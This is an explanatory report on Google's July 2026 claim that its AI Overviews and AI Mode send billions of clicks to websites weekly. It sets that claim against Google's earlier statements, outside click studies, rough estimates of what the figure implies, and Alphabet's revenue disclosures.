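# Google's July 2026 claim about clicks from AI search

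## What Google said about clicks from AI search in July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Nick Fox, the senior executive in charge of Google Search, wrote on LinkedIn that the search engine's AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week. A click here means a user's visit to a website from a link that Google showed. Many websites depend on these visits, and their owners feared that AI-written answers would leave people with no reason to visit. The next day Southern (2026), in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*, objected in the trade publication Search Engine Journal that nobody outside Google could check the figure. Google did not yet tell site owners how many AI clicks their own sites received. It began to do so on 1 December 2026, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*.

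### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google calls the AI-written elements in Search, mainly AI Overviews and AI Mode, "AI features". An AI Overview is a summary with links that Google shows on its results page for some searches. A speaker in WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* described it as an AI-generated answer at the top of the page. The unpaid listings, called organic results, appear below it. A reader can click a link in the summary or an organic result. Both visits start from the same search, but only the link in the summary is part of the AI feature.

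AI Mode is a part of Google Search where the user converses with an AI and can reach websites by clicking links in its answers. *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* (Mohan, 2026), by a Google vice president, places it between a traditional search engine and conversational AI, and reports that the average AI Mode search is three times as long as a traditional one. *Explaining Nick Fox* (Rijo, 2026) says Google first offered AI Mode as an experiment in March 2025 and opened it to all US users that May. A wider international release followed in October 2025. By July 2026, Google had joined the two features into what its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called "one seamless Search experience" in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026).

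Google uses its ordinary search systems to find the links in its AI answers. In its guide for website owners, Google calls the technique retrieval-augmented generation. The ranking systems behind normal search results first retrieve relevant, up-to-date pages from Google's index, its store of known web pages. The AI then uses information from those pages to write a response, and Google adds clickable links to pages that support it. The model also generates related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model may also search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. According to Rijo, Fox said in April 2026 that AI Mode can split one request into "tens, maybe hundreds, maybe even thousands" of such searches. A site can therefore get a link in an answer to a question that its pages do not address directly.

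A page is eligible for Google's AI search features only if it is in Google's index, it can appear in Search with a snippet (the short extract under a listing), and its owner has not opted out. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, published on 3 June 2026, announced tests of a switch that removes a site from AI features. Sites that use it get no traffic from those features.

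In the same announcement, Google said that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly active users and that AI Mode had passed one billion. EconoTimes still used these figures on 19 October in *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, and pointed out that Google had not disclosed how far the two audiences overlap. Adding them up to 3.5 billion would count many people twice. It is also unclear how much each person uses either feature. AI Overviews appear on the results page whether or not the searcher wanted one, so the size of their audience depends partly on how often Google displays them. The one indication of growth in AI Mode activity is Mohan's statement in May 2026 that the number of queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch, but neither queries nor user totals measure visits to websites.

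### Clicks, impressions and Search Console

An impression is one showing of a link to a site, whether or not anyone clicks it. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, a help page for site owners, says that if an answer links to the same site twice, the two links count as one impression in the site's total. Google counts each page separately when the owner views the numbers by page.

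The click-through rate, or CTR, is clicks divided by impressions. If Google shows links to a bakery's website 1,000 times and people click 20 times, the CTR is 2%. Some researchers divide by searches instead, which can give very different results. Suppose an AI Overview links to four sites and the reader clicks one of them. The CTR is 25% if we divide by the four impressions, but 100% if we divide by the one search. A search that ends without a click is called a zero-click search, and it still adds to the impressions of every site on the screen.

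Clicks and CTR can also move in opposite directions. If the bakery's impressions rise from 1,000 to 3,000 while its CTR falls from 2% to 1%, its clicks rise from 20 to 30. Fox's claim was about the number of clicks, while much of the research that critics cite against Google is about CTR.

Site owners see these numbers in Search Console, Google's free tool for checking how their own site performs in Search. On 3 June 2026, Google started giving a subset of websites separate reports on AI features, which it announced in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). Owners could see their impressions and sort them by page, country, device and date. The reports still had no clicks, and so no CTR, when Fox posted six weeks later.

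### Fox's post

Fox is Google's senior vice president for Knowledge and Information. CapitalG, an investment fund of Google's parent company Alphabet, lists the job as covering Search, Commerce, Ads and Geo (the division that includes Maps). Pichai appointed Fox in October 2024. Liz Reid, the vice president of Search, works under Fox and runs the results page and its AI features, so the press sometimes gives them both the same title. Search Engine Roundtable, in *Google* (2026), called Fox "Google's head of search" and then called Reid the "real head of search".

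Fox joined Google in 2003, and his early work there involved click-through rates. By 2008 he was a leading figure behind the company's system for judging the quality of advertisements. The system's best-known product, a score from 1 to 10, depends heavily on click-through rate. Rijo remarks that when Fox says something about how many clicks Google sends to websites, it usually becomes the company's position. In this case that happened five days after Fox's statement, when Pichai told investors on 22 July that Google was "now sending billions of clicks to websites every week" through its AI features.

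In his LinkedIn post, Fox responded to two worries about AI and search. The first was that AI chatbots would make search engines obsolete. Fox argued that people use Google Search more than ever now that they can ask whatever is on their minds, according to *Google says AI Search sends billions of clicks weekly*, a blog post by PinMeTo, a company that sells local-search marketing services.

Other Google executives have said much the same. Mohan wrote in May that queries were at an all-time high, and Pichai reported in July that Search use had reached a record during the football World Cup. Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reported that in October Pichai spoke of the strongest year-on-year growth in queries in five years. These are all Google's statements about its own traffic. Even if they are accurate, they concern searches, and people can search more while visiting fewer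 websites if the results page gives them enough of an answer.

That possibility was the second worry. The blog Pixel Envy, in *Google Says It Still Sends ‘Billions of Clicks’ to Websites*, reproduced the passage in which Fox took it up. People had asked, Fox wrote, whether AI in Search would mean that users "never click through to websites anymore". He replied in this order:

1. Google continues to send "billions of clicks to the web every day through Search".
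2. Google designed its AI features to connect people to websites.
3. Google now sends "billions of clicks to websites every week through AI features", not counting the rest of Search.

The first statement gives the daily figure, which covers Search as a whole, and the third gives the weekly figure, which covers only the AI features. Fox introduced the daily figure with the words "as we've shared before". Google had used it in a 2021 blog post, and *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) had repeated it. He presented the weekly figure as new, introducing it with "In fact" and "now".

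"Now" suggests that Google had recently reached this level, but Fox did not say when, or what the number was before. He gave no quantity more specific than "billions" for either figure. PinMeTo noted that Google published no baseline, no method and no breakdown relating the weekly number to total clicks from Search. Fox also did not explain what counts as a click "through" an AI feature. It most naturally means a click on a link inside an AI Overview or an AI Mode answer, which would exclude clicks on the organic results underneath.

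Fox framed the worry as people never clicking through to websites, and any large number of clicks is a good answer to that. Most site owners had a milder complaint, that they were getting fewer visits than before, which the post doesn't address. Search Engine Roundtable noted on 20 July that Google was not claiming to send more clicks than it used to, only that it still sent billions. Total clicks from Search could have fallen without contradicting anything in Fox's reply, as long as they stayed in the billions per day.

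Fox closed his LinkedIn post by writing that Google was "just getting started", as TechWyse confirms in *Google Claims AI Search Features Send Billions of Weekly Clicks*.

### The version on X and the link features

Fox also posted a shorter version on X. PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, recorded the time as 9:46 pm on 17 July and counted 22,000 views when it captured the post. Fox repeated the weekly figure but wrote more about the links themselves. He said Google had been improving them "to make it easy for people to click to websites", and that one of his "personal gripes" was when he couldn't easily find a link for something he wanted to explore further. Reid shared Fox's message and added that it was "awesome" to see AI features helping people explore the web.

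Fox named two recent additions. One lets readers link a subscription, such as one to a newspaper, to their Google account so that Google can highlight that publication's articles. The other, Preferred Sources, lets readers pick websites whose links will carry a badge. Google had extended Preferred Sources to AI Overviews and AI Mode on 27 May 2026. It said then that users had selected more than 345,000 different sources and that the badge roughly doubled a link's click-through rate.

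The doubling is one of the few numbers Google has given for its link features, and it is hard to interpret. The doubled rate may still be low, and PPC Land doesn't give the starting rate. Readers who choose a site as a favourite are also more likely than others to click on it, with or without the badge. How much of the difference comes from the badge depends on what Google compared, and Fox's post had no numbers for either feature.

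In its June announcement, Google said it had put more links in the text of AI answers and added previews of the linked websites to encourage people to click through. It was also experimenting with new link designs. Search Engine Roundtable listed news stories inside AI Overviews and better treatment of recipes among Google's efforts to raise clicks.

Fox wrote on X, "We're not done with this work", and Google did keep changing the links. On 15 October, *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again* (Schwartz, 2026) reported another redesign, which changed the links and the rows of link cards in both features. Schwartz wrote that Google always says such changes are meant to encourage clicks, but that it felt to him as if the efforts kept failing. Site owners could not look up their own AI clicks in Search Console until six weeks later.

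## Google's earlier statements about clicks to websites

The daily figure that Fox repeated goes back to at least 2021, and Google's wording for it hardly changed over the next five years. But in 2021 the company also said its traffic to websites grew every year, while by 2025 it said only that clicks were "relatively stable".

### The 2021 reply to a zero-click study

On 22 March 2021 Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the marketing company SparkToro, published an estimate of how common zero-click searches were on Google. He used data from Similarweb, which tracks browsing on a panel of more than 100 million devices. SparkToro's *In 2020, Two Thirds of Google Searches Ended Without a Click* (2021) put the share at 64.82% worldwide and 77.22% on mobile devices. About 34% of searches led to a click on an organic result and under 2% to a click on an advertisement. Fishkin warned that the term "zero-click"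 was slightly misleading, because it covered searches in which people clicked something on Google's own page, such as a local business's phone number.

Google replied two days later through Danny Sullivan, its public liaison for Search, according to The Weekend Leader's *Google refutes 'zero click' searches claims* (2021). Google said that its search engine "sends billions of clicks to websites every day" and that it had sent more traffic to the open web every year since the company began. Sullivan called the zero-click claim misleading and listed reasons a search might end without a click. Someone who searches for "sneakers" may then search for "black sneakers", which makes the first search a zero-click search even if the person later visits a shop's website. Others want only a sports score or a weather forecast, phone a business, or open an app.

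Sullivan described the number of clicks only as "billions". He gave no growth rate and no Google estimate of the share of searches that end without a click. Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that Google said people reword their searches "so frequently" without saying how often. Sullivan's post was more specific about local results, which it said led to over 2 billion website visits a month.

Google's figure of billions of clicks a day was consistent with SparkToro's estimate that most searches produce none. Fishkin's data covered about 5.1 trillion searches in 2020. If a third of them led to an organic click, that would be about 1.7 trillion searches, or nearly 5 billion a day.

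### Clicks after the launch of AI Overviews

When Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, its *Generative AI in Search* stated that the links inside them "get more clicks than if the page had appeared as a traditional web listing". This compares a link's clicks in two positions but leaves out clicks on the rest of the results page. For example, a link might get three clicks in the AI Overview instead of two in the ordinary list, while the links underneath lose ten between them. Pichai made a similar claim about click-through rates, and Search Engine Land reported in *Google Search boss* that it had seen no evidence for it.

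By May 2025 several outside studies had reported lower click-through rates on pages with AI Overviews. Fox objected on the AI Inside podcast on 21 May that, in some of the studies, the traffic losses attributed to AI had happened before AI Overviews launched, PPC Land reported. His objection is fair against a report about one site's falling traffic, but weaker against a study that compares searches with and without an AI Overview.

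Fox also said that "from our point of view the web is thriving". His evidence was that Google's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, had found 45% more unique new pages in April 2025 than in April 2023. This figure measures how much people publish, which can rise even while each page gets fewer visitors. In *Google Questions AI Overview Click Studies & Says Web Is Thriving* (2025), Search Engine Roundtable asked why Google didn't prove its point by separating the AI clicks in Search Console.

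A few months later, Google wrote in a legal filing that "the open web is already in rapid decline" (Fortune, 2025). The case was about Google's advertising business, and the company was arguing that a break-up would hurt publishers who rely on display advertising. Describing the web as struggling helped that argument, much as describing it as thriving helped Fox's. Neither description measures how many clicks Search was sending to websites.

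Google repeated the daily figure in July 2025, when the Pew Research Center published a study of how AI summaries affect clicking. It told Search Engine Roundtable that it consistently sent billions of clicks a day to websites and had "not observed significant drops in aggregate web traffic". Google did not say how large a drop it would consider significant, and its statement about aggregate traffic does not rule out heavy losses at individual sites.

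### Reid's post of August 2025

Two weeks after the Pew study, on 6 August, Reid published Google's fullest statement on the subject. She wrote that the overall number of organic clicks that websites received from Google had been "relatively stable" compared with the year before, and that "slightly more quality clicks" were among them. She said reports of dramatic declines in total traffic were inaccurate and often relied on flawed methods, isolated examples or changes that came before the AI features. She repeated that Google sent billions of clicks to websites every day.

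The post had no figures for any of this. "Relatively stable" could describe a small rise or a small fall, and Reid did not say which. She also did not repeat Sullivan's claim that traffic grew every year. If traffic had still been clearly growing, she would probably have said so.

The choice of years is also a problem. AI Overviews had been live in the United States for over a year by summer 2025, so a comparison with the previous summer is mostly between two periods that both had AI Overviews. Search Engine Roundtable asked how 2025 compared with two or three years earlier, and said Google was criticising other people's time frames while its own had the same problem. The comparison has some value because Google expanded AI Overviews and launched AI Mode during that year, but it cannot show how the original launch affected clicks.

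Reid acknowledged that some sites were losing traffic while others gained it, which she attributed to people increasingly choosing forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts. Critics quoted in *Google told to ‘stop the BS’* (Tobitt, 2025) thought the gains were going largely to Reddit and to YouTube, which Google owns. Reid did not say in her post whether the total included clicks to YouTube. The search consultant Lily Ray asked whether hundreds of thousands of Search Console screenshots showing steady or rising impressions but falling clicks also counted as "isolated examples". However, screenshots from sites that lost clicks cannot show how total clicks changed, because owners whose traffic held up have less reason to post theirs.

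### Quality clicks and bounce clicks

Reid defined quality clicks as those where users "don't quickly click back" to the results, but did not say how many seconds count as "quickly" or what share of clicks meet the definition. David Buttle, a media consultant whom Tobitt interviewed, was wrong to complain that Google had not defined the term at all.

Google (2025) had already told site owners in May 2025 that visitors who came from results pages with AI Overviews were more likely to spend more time on their sites. But at a press session for Google Marketing Live, the company's advertising event, an executive described more time on site as something "we hope to see over time". The executive said Google had no data to share on it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Claims AI Search Delivers ‘Quality Clicks’ Despite Traffic Loss*.

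Reid later described the clicks that AI Overviews remove. She called them "bounced clicks" when speaking to the Wall Street Journal in October 2025, and "bounce clicks" on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast in April 2026. On the podcast, she said that people who wanted one fact used to open a page, see the fact and go straight back, but now the AI Overview gives it to them. She said people who want to read an article for five minutes still click. Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop* also quotes her as saying that AI Overviews may point people to the right page, so that fewer of them return at once because they "weren't happy".

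Reid's measure counts two different kinds of visit as low quality. In the first, a reader lands on the wrong page and leaves, having gained nothing, and the site has probably gained little. In the second, a reader finds what they wanted, such as a shop's opening hours, in five seconds. That visit was successful for the reader, and the site may have earned money from it if it runs advertisements.

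An example with invented numbers shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose websites received 30 quality clicks and 10 bounces last year, and 31 quality clicks and 9 bounces this year. The total stays at 40 and quality clicks rise slightly, as Reid wrote in August. If AI Overviews had instead removed six of the ten bounces and nothing else had changed, the total would have dropped to 34. The total can therefore stay stable after a large loss of bounces only if new clicks replace most of them. Google's explanation is that people search more, which gives them more chances to click.

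Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* found no supporting data in the August post or either interview. Outside studies that only count clicks cannot show whether Google's explanation is right, because they do not separate short visits from long ones. PPC Land reported that a randomised experiment published in April 2026 measured quick returns and time on page, and found no meaningful difference between people who saw AI Overviews and people who did not.

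### More searches and the same number of clicks

Reid also wrote that people were "searching more than ever", and Pichai had told investors in July 2025 that query volumes were up on the year before, according to MediaPost. Reid did not conclude that the click-through rate had fallen, but Laurence O'Toole, whose company Authoritas had carried out one of the click studies, asked Tobitt whether more searches and level clicks did not imply that it had. Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* argued that Google had "effectively" confirmed a lower rate.

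Suppose people make 100 searches in the first year and click 40 times, which is 0.40 clicks per search. In the second year they make 110 searches and again click 40 times:

40 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.36

Clicks per search have fallen by about 9%, although websites as a group get as many visits as before. Clicks would have had to rise to 44 for the rate to stay the same.

O'Toole and Pixel Envy both referred to click-through rate, but this calculation divides clicks by searches. Dividing by impressions would give a steeper fall if, as Reid wrote, people now see more links on each page. With 10 links per search in the first year and 12 in the second, impressions would rise from 1,000 to 1,320, and the click-through rate would fall from 4% to about 3%.

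The inference assumes that searches grew faster than clicks over the same period, which Google's statements suggest but do not establish. If searches and clicks had both risen by 2%, Google could have described them as it did, and the number of clicks per search would not have changed. The executives at Google Marketing Live mentioned a 10% increase in queries, but they tied it to AI-enhanced search, and Reid gave no growth figure for Search as a whole.

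Some of the extra searches may be follow-up questions. Google's executives said that people now ask a first question, then another, and only then decide which website to visit. Someone who used to make one search and one click might now make three searches and one click. Clicks per search would fall by two thirds, but the person would visit as many websites as before. This is the same as Sullivan's "black sneakers" argument.

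Even a real fall in the rate does not mean that any site lost visits. In the example, the original 100 searches may still produce 40 clicks, while the 10 new ones are questions about the next full moon and produce none. Or the original searches may now produce only 36 clicks and the new ones 4. Both cases total 40 clicks from 110 searches, but in the second, some sites may have lost visits to AI answers.

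I think the critics were probably right about the direction.

Reid has described the same pattern for advertisements. On Odd Lots, she accepted that some queries now bring fewer ad clicks but said that growth in queries balances this. SparkToro's later estimates for the United States also fit this pattern. They show zero-click searches rising from 60.45% of searches in 2024 to 68.01% in early 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026).

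### From Fox's later interviews to the weekly figure

Fox returned to AI Inside on 15 December 2025 and was more critical of the outside research, calling it "one-offs" and "cherry-picked analyses". His example was a site that had reportedly lost over half its traffic to AI, although the loss came before Google announced AI Overviews. He also conceded that "for sure there are sites that are struggling", PPC Land reported. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Fox said he had seen studies in which AI results sent some sites more traffic. He described "driving clicks" as the main way Google works with publishers, but did not say how many clicks the AI features drove.

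In an interview with the podcaster Bernard Marr, published on 23 April 2026, Fox called himself a "web optimist" and said that Google put "far more effort" into links than any other AI product did. As an example, he cited a new Chrome design that opens a linked page beside the AI Mode answer, which he said increased the click-through rate. The detailed account by PPC Land (2026) includes no figure for that increase or for clicks from AI features.

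Fox supplied a weekly click figure twelve weeks later. Southern reviewed Google's blog posts and its executives' statements from before 17 July 2026 and found no earlier click figure specific to AI features. Until then, Google had compared links inside AI Overviews with ordinary listings or described how long visitors stayed, but it had not published a count of clicks.

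## How much "billions of clicks a week" tells us

Fox said only "billions", but the word has a lower limit, and Google has published a rough count of its searches. From these we can estimate how large the weekly figure might be and how often people would have to click to produce it. The calculations below are our own, and we use a range wherever Google has not published the number we need.

### The two figures on one time scale

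"Billions" is plural, so it means at least 2 billion. Google accepted a similar reading in 2016. It would say only that it handled "trillions" of searches a year, but it confirmed that people could safely take this to mean 2 trillion or more, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*.

"Billions" has no firm upper limit, but a company with 20 billion clicks to report would probably say "tens of billions". The examples here go up to 9 billion a week for the AI features and 10 billion a day for Search as a whole, though larger numbers would also be consistent with Fox's statement.

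To compare the two figures, we have to multiply the daily one by seven. Two billion clicks a day is 14 billion a week, and 10 billion a day is 70 billion a week. Clicks from AI features are part of this total and do not come on top of it. Google told site owners in June 2026 that the overall performance report in Search Console includes the data from AI features. The smallest and largest shares are then:

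2 ÷ 70 ≈ 3%

9 ÷ 14 ≈ 64%

The table gives the AI features' share of all clicks from Search for some values in between.

| AI clicks per week | If Search sends 2 billion a day | If Search sends 5 billion a day | If Search sends 10 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 14% | 6% | 3% |
| 5 billion | 36% | 14% | 7% |
| 9 billion | 64% | 26% | 13% |

Fox's statement would be true whether the AI features were a minor source of visits, at 3%, or the main one, at 64%. If "billions" meant the same number both times it appears in the post, the AI share would be only one seventh, or 14%, although a reader might assume from the repeated word that the two amounts are similar.

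One site tried to measure its own share by opting out of the AI features and seeing how many clicks it lost. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports the result. That estimate is well inside the range, but so is almost any plausible share for a site, and one site is a poor guide to the whole web.

We can also divide the clicks among users. AI Overviews and AI Mode together had roughly 2.5 to 3.5 billion monthly users in June, depending on how many people used both. Two billion clicks a week is about 8.7 billion a month, or about three per user. Nine billion clicks a week would be between 11 and 16 per user per month.

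### Why Google may have chosen the week

Fox's switch from days to weeks suggests that the AI features were sending fewer than 2 billion clicks a day, or 14 billion a week. At 2 billion a day, Fox could have written "billions every day" about them too, which would have been a stronger claim and easier to compare with the daily figure in the same post. The weekly total may have been below 7 billion, because above that Fox could have written "over a billion a day". At the low end, 2 billion a week is about 286 million a day, and "hundreds of millions" a day would have looked small next to "billions".

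Google may track these clicks by the week because people search differently at weekends, or it may have wanted a statement that would stay true if the number dipped. Both explanations are only guesses from the wording. Pichai repeated the weekly figure to investors, and companies tend to be cautious about what they tell investors.

### How many searches Google handles

Google's most recent count of its searches comes from its advertising business. In *AI, personalization and the future of shopping*, Srinivasan (2025), then the vice president in charge of advertising and commerce, wrote, "We already see more than 5 trillion searches on Google annually." According to a footnote, the number comes from internal data from January 2025. Search Engine Land noted that it was Google's first update since 2016. On the same day, Fishkin published an independent estimate of 5.9 trillion, which he thought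 was a little high because his data came mostly from wealthier countries, where people search more.

Google was still using the number a year later. Its vice president for global ads, Dan Taylor, spoke at a media briefing in March 2026. Daily Tribune's *Google supercharges search and ads* (2026) put the volume at about five trillion searches a year and growing. Think with Google, the company's marketing site, also used "over 5 trillion" in its review of 2025. The actual volume was probably higher by the time of Fox's post, given the rapid growth in queries that Pichai described in October.

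Five trillion searches a year is about 96 billion a week, or 13.7 billion a day. If the yearly total had grown to 6 trillion by July 2026, that would be about 115 billion a week.

The search count helps narrow down the AI share. SparkToro found that about 32% of US searches in early 2026 led to at least one click. If that held worldwide, about 4.4 billion searches a day, or 31 billion a week, would lead to a click. The AI share would then be about 6% if the AI features sent 2 billion clicks a week, and about 29% if they sent 9 billion.

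This is a rough estimate. Tech Newsday reported that SparkToro's share includes clicks on advertisements and on Google's own services, such as Maps and YouTube, which inflates the estimate of visits to other websites. The share also counts a search with three clicks only once, which lowers the estimate. The data leave out Google's mobile search app, where SparkToro thought even fewer searches might end in a click, according to Search Engine Land. Still, 10 billion clicks a day would require 73 clicks for every 100 searches, more than twice SparkToro's share, so the 3% case is unlikely.

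### The click rate that the claim implies

To turn the weekly figure into a rate, we need to know how many searches show an AI Overview. Estimates of the share range from about a fifth to about half. SparkToro put it at over 20% of US searches in early 2026. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, found AI Overviews in 20.5% of 146 million results, according to Search Engine Journal. A marketing blog, Digital Applied (2026), gives about 48% for March 2026, based on a mix of other companies' trackers.

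Suppose for now that every AI click comes from an AI Overview. If 20% of searches show one, that is about 19 billion searches a week, and if 50% do, it is 48 billion. The lowest reading of Fox's claim then gives:

2 billion ÷ 19.2 billion ≈ 10 clicks per 100 searches with an AI Overview

2 billion ÷ 48 billion ≈ 4 clicks per 100 searches with an AI Overview

If Google handles 6 trillion searches a year, the results fall slightly, to about 9 and 3.5.

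These are rates per search. Click-through rates in Search Console are per impression, so they would be lower. With three links in each AI Overview, 10 clicks per 100 searches would be a click-through rate of about 3.5%, and 4 clicks per 100 would be about 1.4%. More links would lower these rates further. A site owner whose AI click-through rate is 2% therefore has no reason to think Fox's figure is wrong.

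The best-known outside measurement implies a much lower number. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which followed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, found that people clicked a link inside the AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. At that rate, AI Overviews would send about 190 million clicks a week if they appeared on 20% of searches, and about 480 million if they appeared on half.

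Even if Google showed an AI Overview on every search, Pew's 1% click rate would produce only 960 million clicks a week, less than half the minimum consistent with Fox's claim. Pew rounded its result, but even 1.5% would give only about 1.4 billion. So either people clicked more in July 2026 than Pew's panel did, Google counted clicks that Pew did not, or Fox's figure was wrong.

### What could explain the difference from Pew's result

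AI Mode is the most obvious source of the remaining clicks, since Fox's figure includes it and Pew measured only the summaries on the results page. If AI Overviews appeared on 20% of searches and people clicked at the rate Pew found, AI Mode would have to supply the other 1.8 billion clicks a week, or about eight a month for each of its billion users. That seems possible for people who use it regularly, but many of the billion may have tried it only once or twice.

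SparkToro's data make such a large contribution from AI Mode look less likely. Tech Newsday reported that only 0.34% of US searches moved into AI Mode between January and April 2026. If the same share applied worldwide, that would be about 330 million searches a week, and each would have to lead to more than five clicks to contribute that much. But the share probably understates AI Mode's use in July, because people can open AI Mode without starting from an ordinary search, one visit can contain several questions, and use was growing quickly.

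Readers can also click more than one link. Pew looked only at the next page a person visited, so it counted someone who opened three links from one summary once. It also checked only a summary's first three links, so it could miss a click on the fourth. Pew might have missed a fair number of clicks for these reasons, but multiple clicks alone would explain a tenfold difference only if everyone who clicked opened ten links.

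Pew's data also cover only the United States and were 16 months old when Fox posted. By March 2026, AI Overviews were available in over 200 countries and territories and in more than 40 languages, according to the Daily Tribune. People elsewhere may click more or less than Americans do. Click rates can also change quickly. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that the click-through rate of organic results on searches with AI Overviews rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026). Those clicks were on ordinary listings, not links in the summary, but such a fast change is a good reason not to rely too much on a measurement from the previous year.

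Google redesigned its links several times between Pew's study and Fox's post. Google says its Preferred Sources badge doubles the click rate of the links that carry it. If the redesigns had also doubled Pew's rate, it would have risen from 1% to 2%.

Several of these changes together could produce 2 billion clicks a week. Suppose that AI Overviews appear on half of all searches, that people click a link in 2% of them, and that those who click open 1.5 links on average. That makes 1.44 billion clicks a week. AI Mode would then need to add 560 million, or two to three clicks per user per month. These numbers are invented, but none is extreme, so Pew's 1% does not refute Fox's claim.

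The weekly figure is probably much nearer to 2 billion than to 9 billion, unless AI Mode sends far more traffic than SparkToro's data suggest. If AI Overviews appeared on half of searches, every 100 searches that showed one would have to lead to 19 clicks on its links for AI Overviews alone to send 9 billion clicks a week. If they appeared on a fifth of searches, it would take 47 clicks. Pew's panel clicked an ordinary result in only 15% of visits to search pages without an AI summary.

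Lastly, Google may be counting more than clicks on the links inside AI answers. The Keyword's *Google adds AI Mode traffic data to Search Console reports* explained that Search Console counts an AI Mode click when someone follows a link inside the answer, but Fox did not say whether the weekly figure uses the same rule. Google also places ads within AI Overviews, and clicks on those could arguably come "through" an AI feature.

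The widest definition would include every click on a results page that has an AI Overview. Pew's panel clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to such pages, so adding the 1% gives about 9 clicks per 100 such searches. With AI Overviews on 20% of searches, that makes 1.7 billion clicks a week, or just over 2 billion at Fishkin's estimate of 5.9 trillion searches a year. This definition would nearly reconcile the two figures without any change in people's behavior. There is no evidence that Google used it, and it would be an odd reading of Fox's words, but Google did not publish a definition that rules it out.

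### What a count lacks without a baseline, a trend or a denominator

A baseline would show how many clicks websites would have received from the same searches without the AI features. Pew's numbers can illustrate why this matters, although, as EconoTimes pointed out, the study did not establish that the summaries caused people to click less. Suppose that 100 searches without an AI Overview bring 15 clicks, and that adding one cuts the clicks on ordinary results to 8. If the AI Overview's own links get 4 clicks, the total falls to 12, but if they get 10, it rises to 18. Either is consistent with 2 billion AI clicks a week, depending on how often AI Overviews appear. We therefore cannot tell from the weekly figure whether AI Overviews raise or lower the number of visits.

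A trend would show whether AI clicks are growing, but growth would be ambiguous too. According to Digital Applied, the share of results pages with an AI Overview rose from about 30% in December 2025 to about 48% in March 2026. If people kept clicking at the same rate, the additional AI Overviews alone would have increased AI clicks by about 60%. Some of those clicks would have replaced clicks on organic results.

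PPC Land reported that one person who replied to Fox on X called the weekly figure "a vanity metric without a denominator". The denominator is the number of searches or impressions that produced the clicks. If the number of searches that showed an AI feature were known, anyone could calculate a single click rate instead of a range of 4 to 10 clicks per 100 searches. Since 1 December 2026, Search Console has shown site owners their AI click-through rate as well as their clicks, which gives them a denominator for their own sites. They cannot work out the worldwide rate from it, because the data covers only their own links.

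## Search Engine Journal's criticism and the contrast with Alphabet's earnings

Matt Southern, a senior news writer at Search Engine Journal, criticised the weekly figure in two articles. The first came out on 18 July 2026, the day after Fox's post. The second came out in the week of 22 July, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported its second-quarter results. It compared Alphabet's exact revenue figures with Google's vague click figures. Google began showing site owners their AI clicks more than four months later, so one of Southern's main complaints no longer applies.

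### The article of 18 July

Southern began by noting that both of Fox's figures lacked a baseline, a denominator and a method. The method matters because it determines which clicks count. Fox's post did not say whether Google counts one visit or two when someone clicks a link, returns to the AI answer and clicks the same link again, or how it treats clicks by automated programs.

Southern then compared the two figures. Both are in "billions", but one is per day and the other per week, so readers cannot tell what share of Google's clicks comes from the AI features. It could be anywhere from about 3% to 64%.

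There was also no earlier count of AI clicks to compare with the new one. A second figure would help only if Google counted clicks the same way both times.

Southern's last objection was that site owners had no data of their own on clicks from AI search. In July, the AI reports in Search Console showed only impressions. Google had said it would gradually add other measures but had not said which ones or when.

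Search Engine Journal had already complained about the missing click data when Google released its switch for opting out of AI features. Suppose a bakery's website gets 500 clicks a week from Search. If 10 of them come through AI features, the owner can opt out and lose little traffic, but if 150 do, opting out could hurt the business. In July the owner couldn't tell which was the case, because Search Console showed a total of 500 either way and Fox's figure was worldwide.

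### Search revenue in the second quarter

In Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q2* (2026), Southern discussed "Google Search & other", the category that brings in most of Alphabet's advertising revenue. The category earned $63.27 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 June 2026, 17% more than a year earlier. Its growth rates in the previous five quarters were 10, 12, 15, 17 and 19%, so this was the first slowdown in the series.

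Alphabet's own documents confirm the two rates for 2026. Alphabet (2026) reported revenue of $63,271 million, against $54,190 million in the same quarter of 2025:

63,271 ÷ 54,190 ≈ 1.168

That is growth of 16.8%. Alphabet's quarterly filing, *Form 10-Q* (2026), also gives first-half totals for both years. Subtracting the second quarter leaves first-quarter revenue of $60,399 million in 2026 and $50,702 million in 2025, which is growth of 19.1%. Neither document includes revenue for 2024, so we cannot use them to check the growth rates for 2025. Alphabet (2025) reported double-digit growth in Search for the second quarter of 2025, which is consistent with Southern's 12%.

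Southern argued that anyone can follow the revenue from quarter to quarter because Alphabet keeps its definitions the same. Google publishes nothing similar about visits to websites. Southern called this "two different disclosure standards within the same company".

The filing contains a closer comparison, which Southern did not use. Every quarter, Alphabet reports the change in paid clicks, meaning clicks on advertisements. They rose 13% in the second quarter, and the average price of a click rose 3%:

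1.13 × 1.03 ≈ 1.16

This matches the growth in revenue, allowing for rounding. Alphabet discloses the percentage change in paid clicks but not the number of clicks. It could do the same for clicks on unpaid links, which would show site owners the trend without revealing the total. Barry Schwartz made a similar complaint at Search Engine Roundtable in August 2025, wishing Google would be as specific about clicks to websites as it had been about ad performance with and without AI Overviews.

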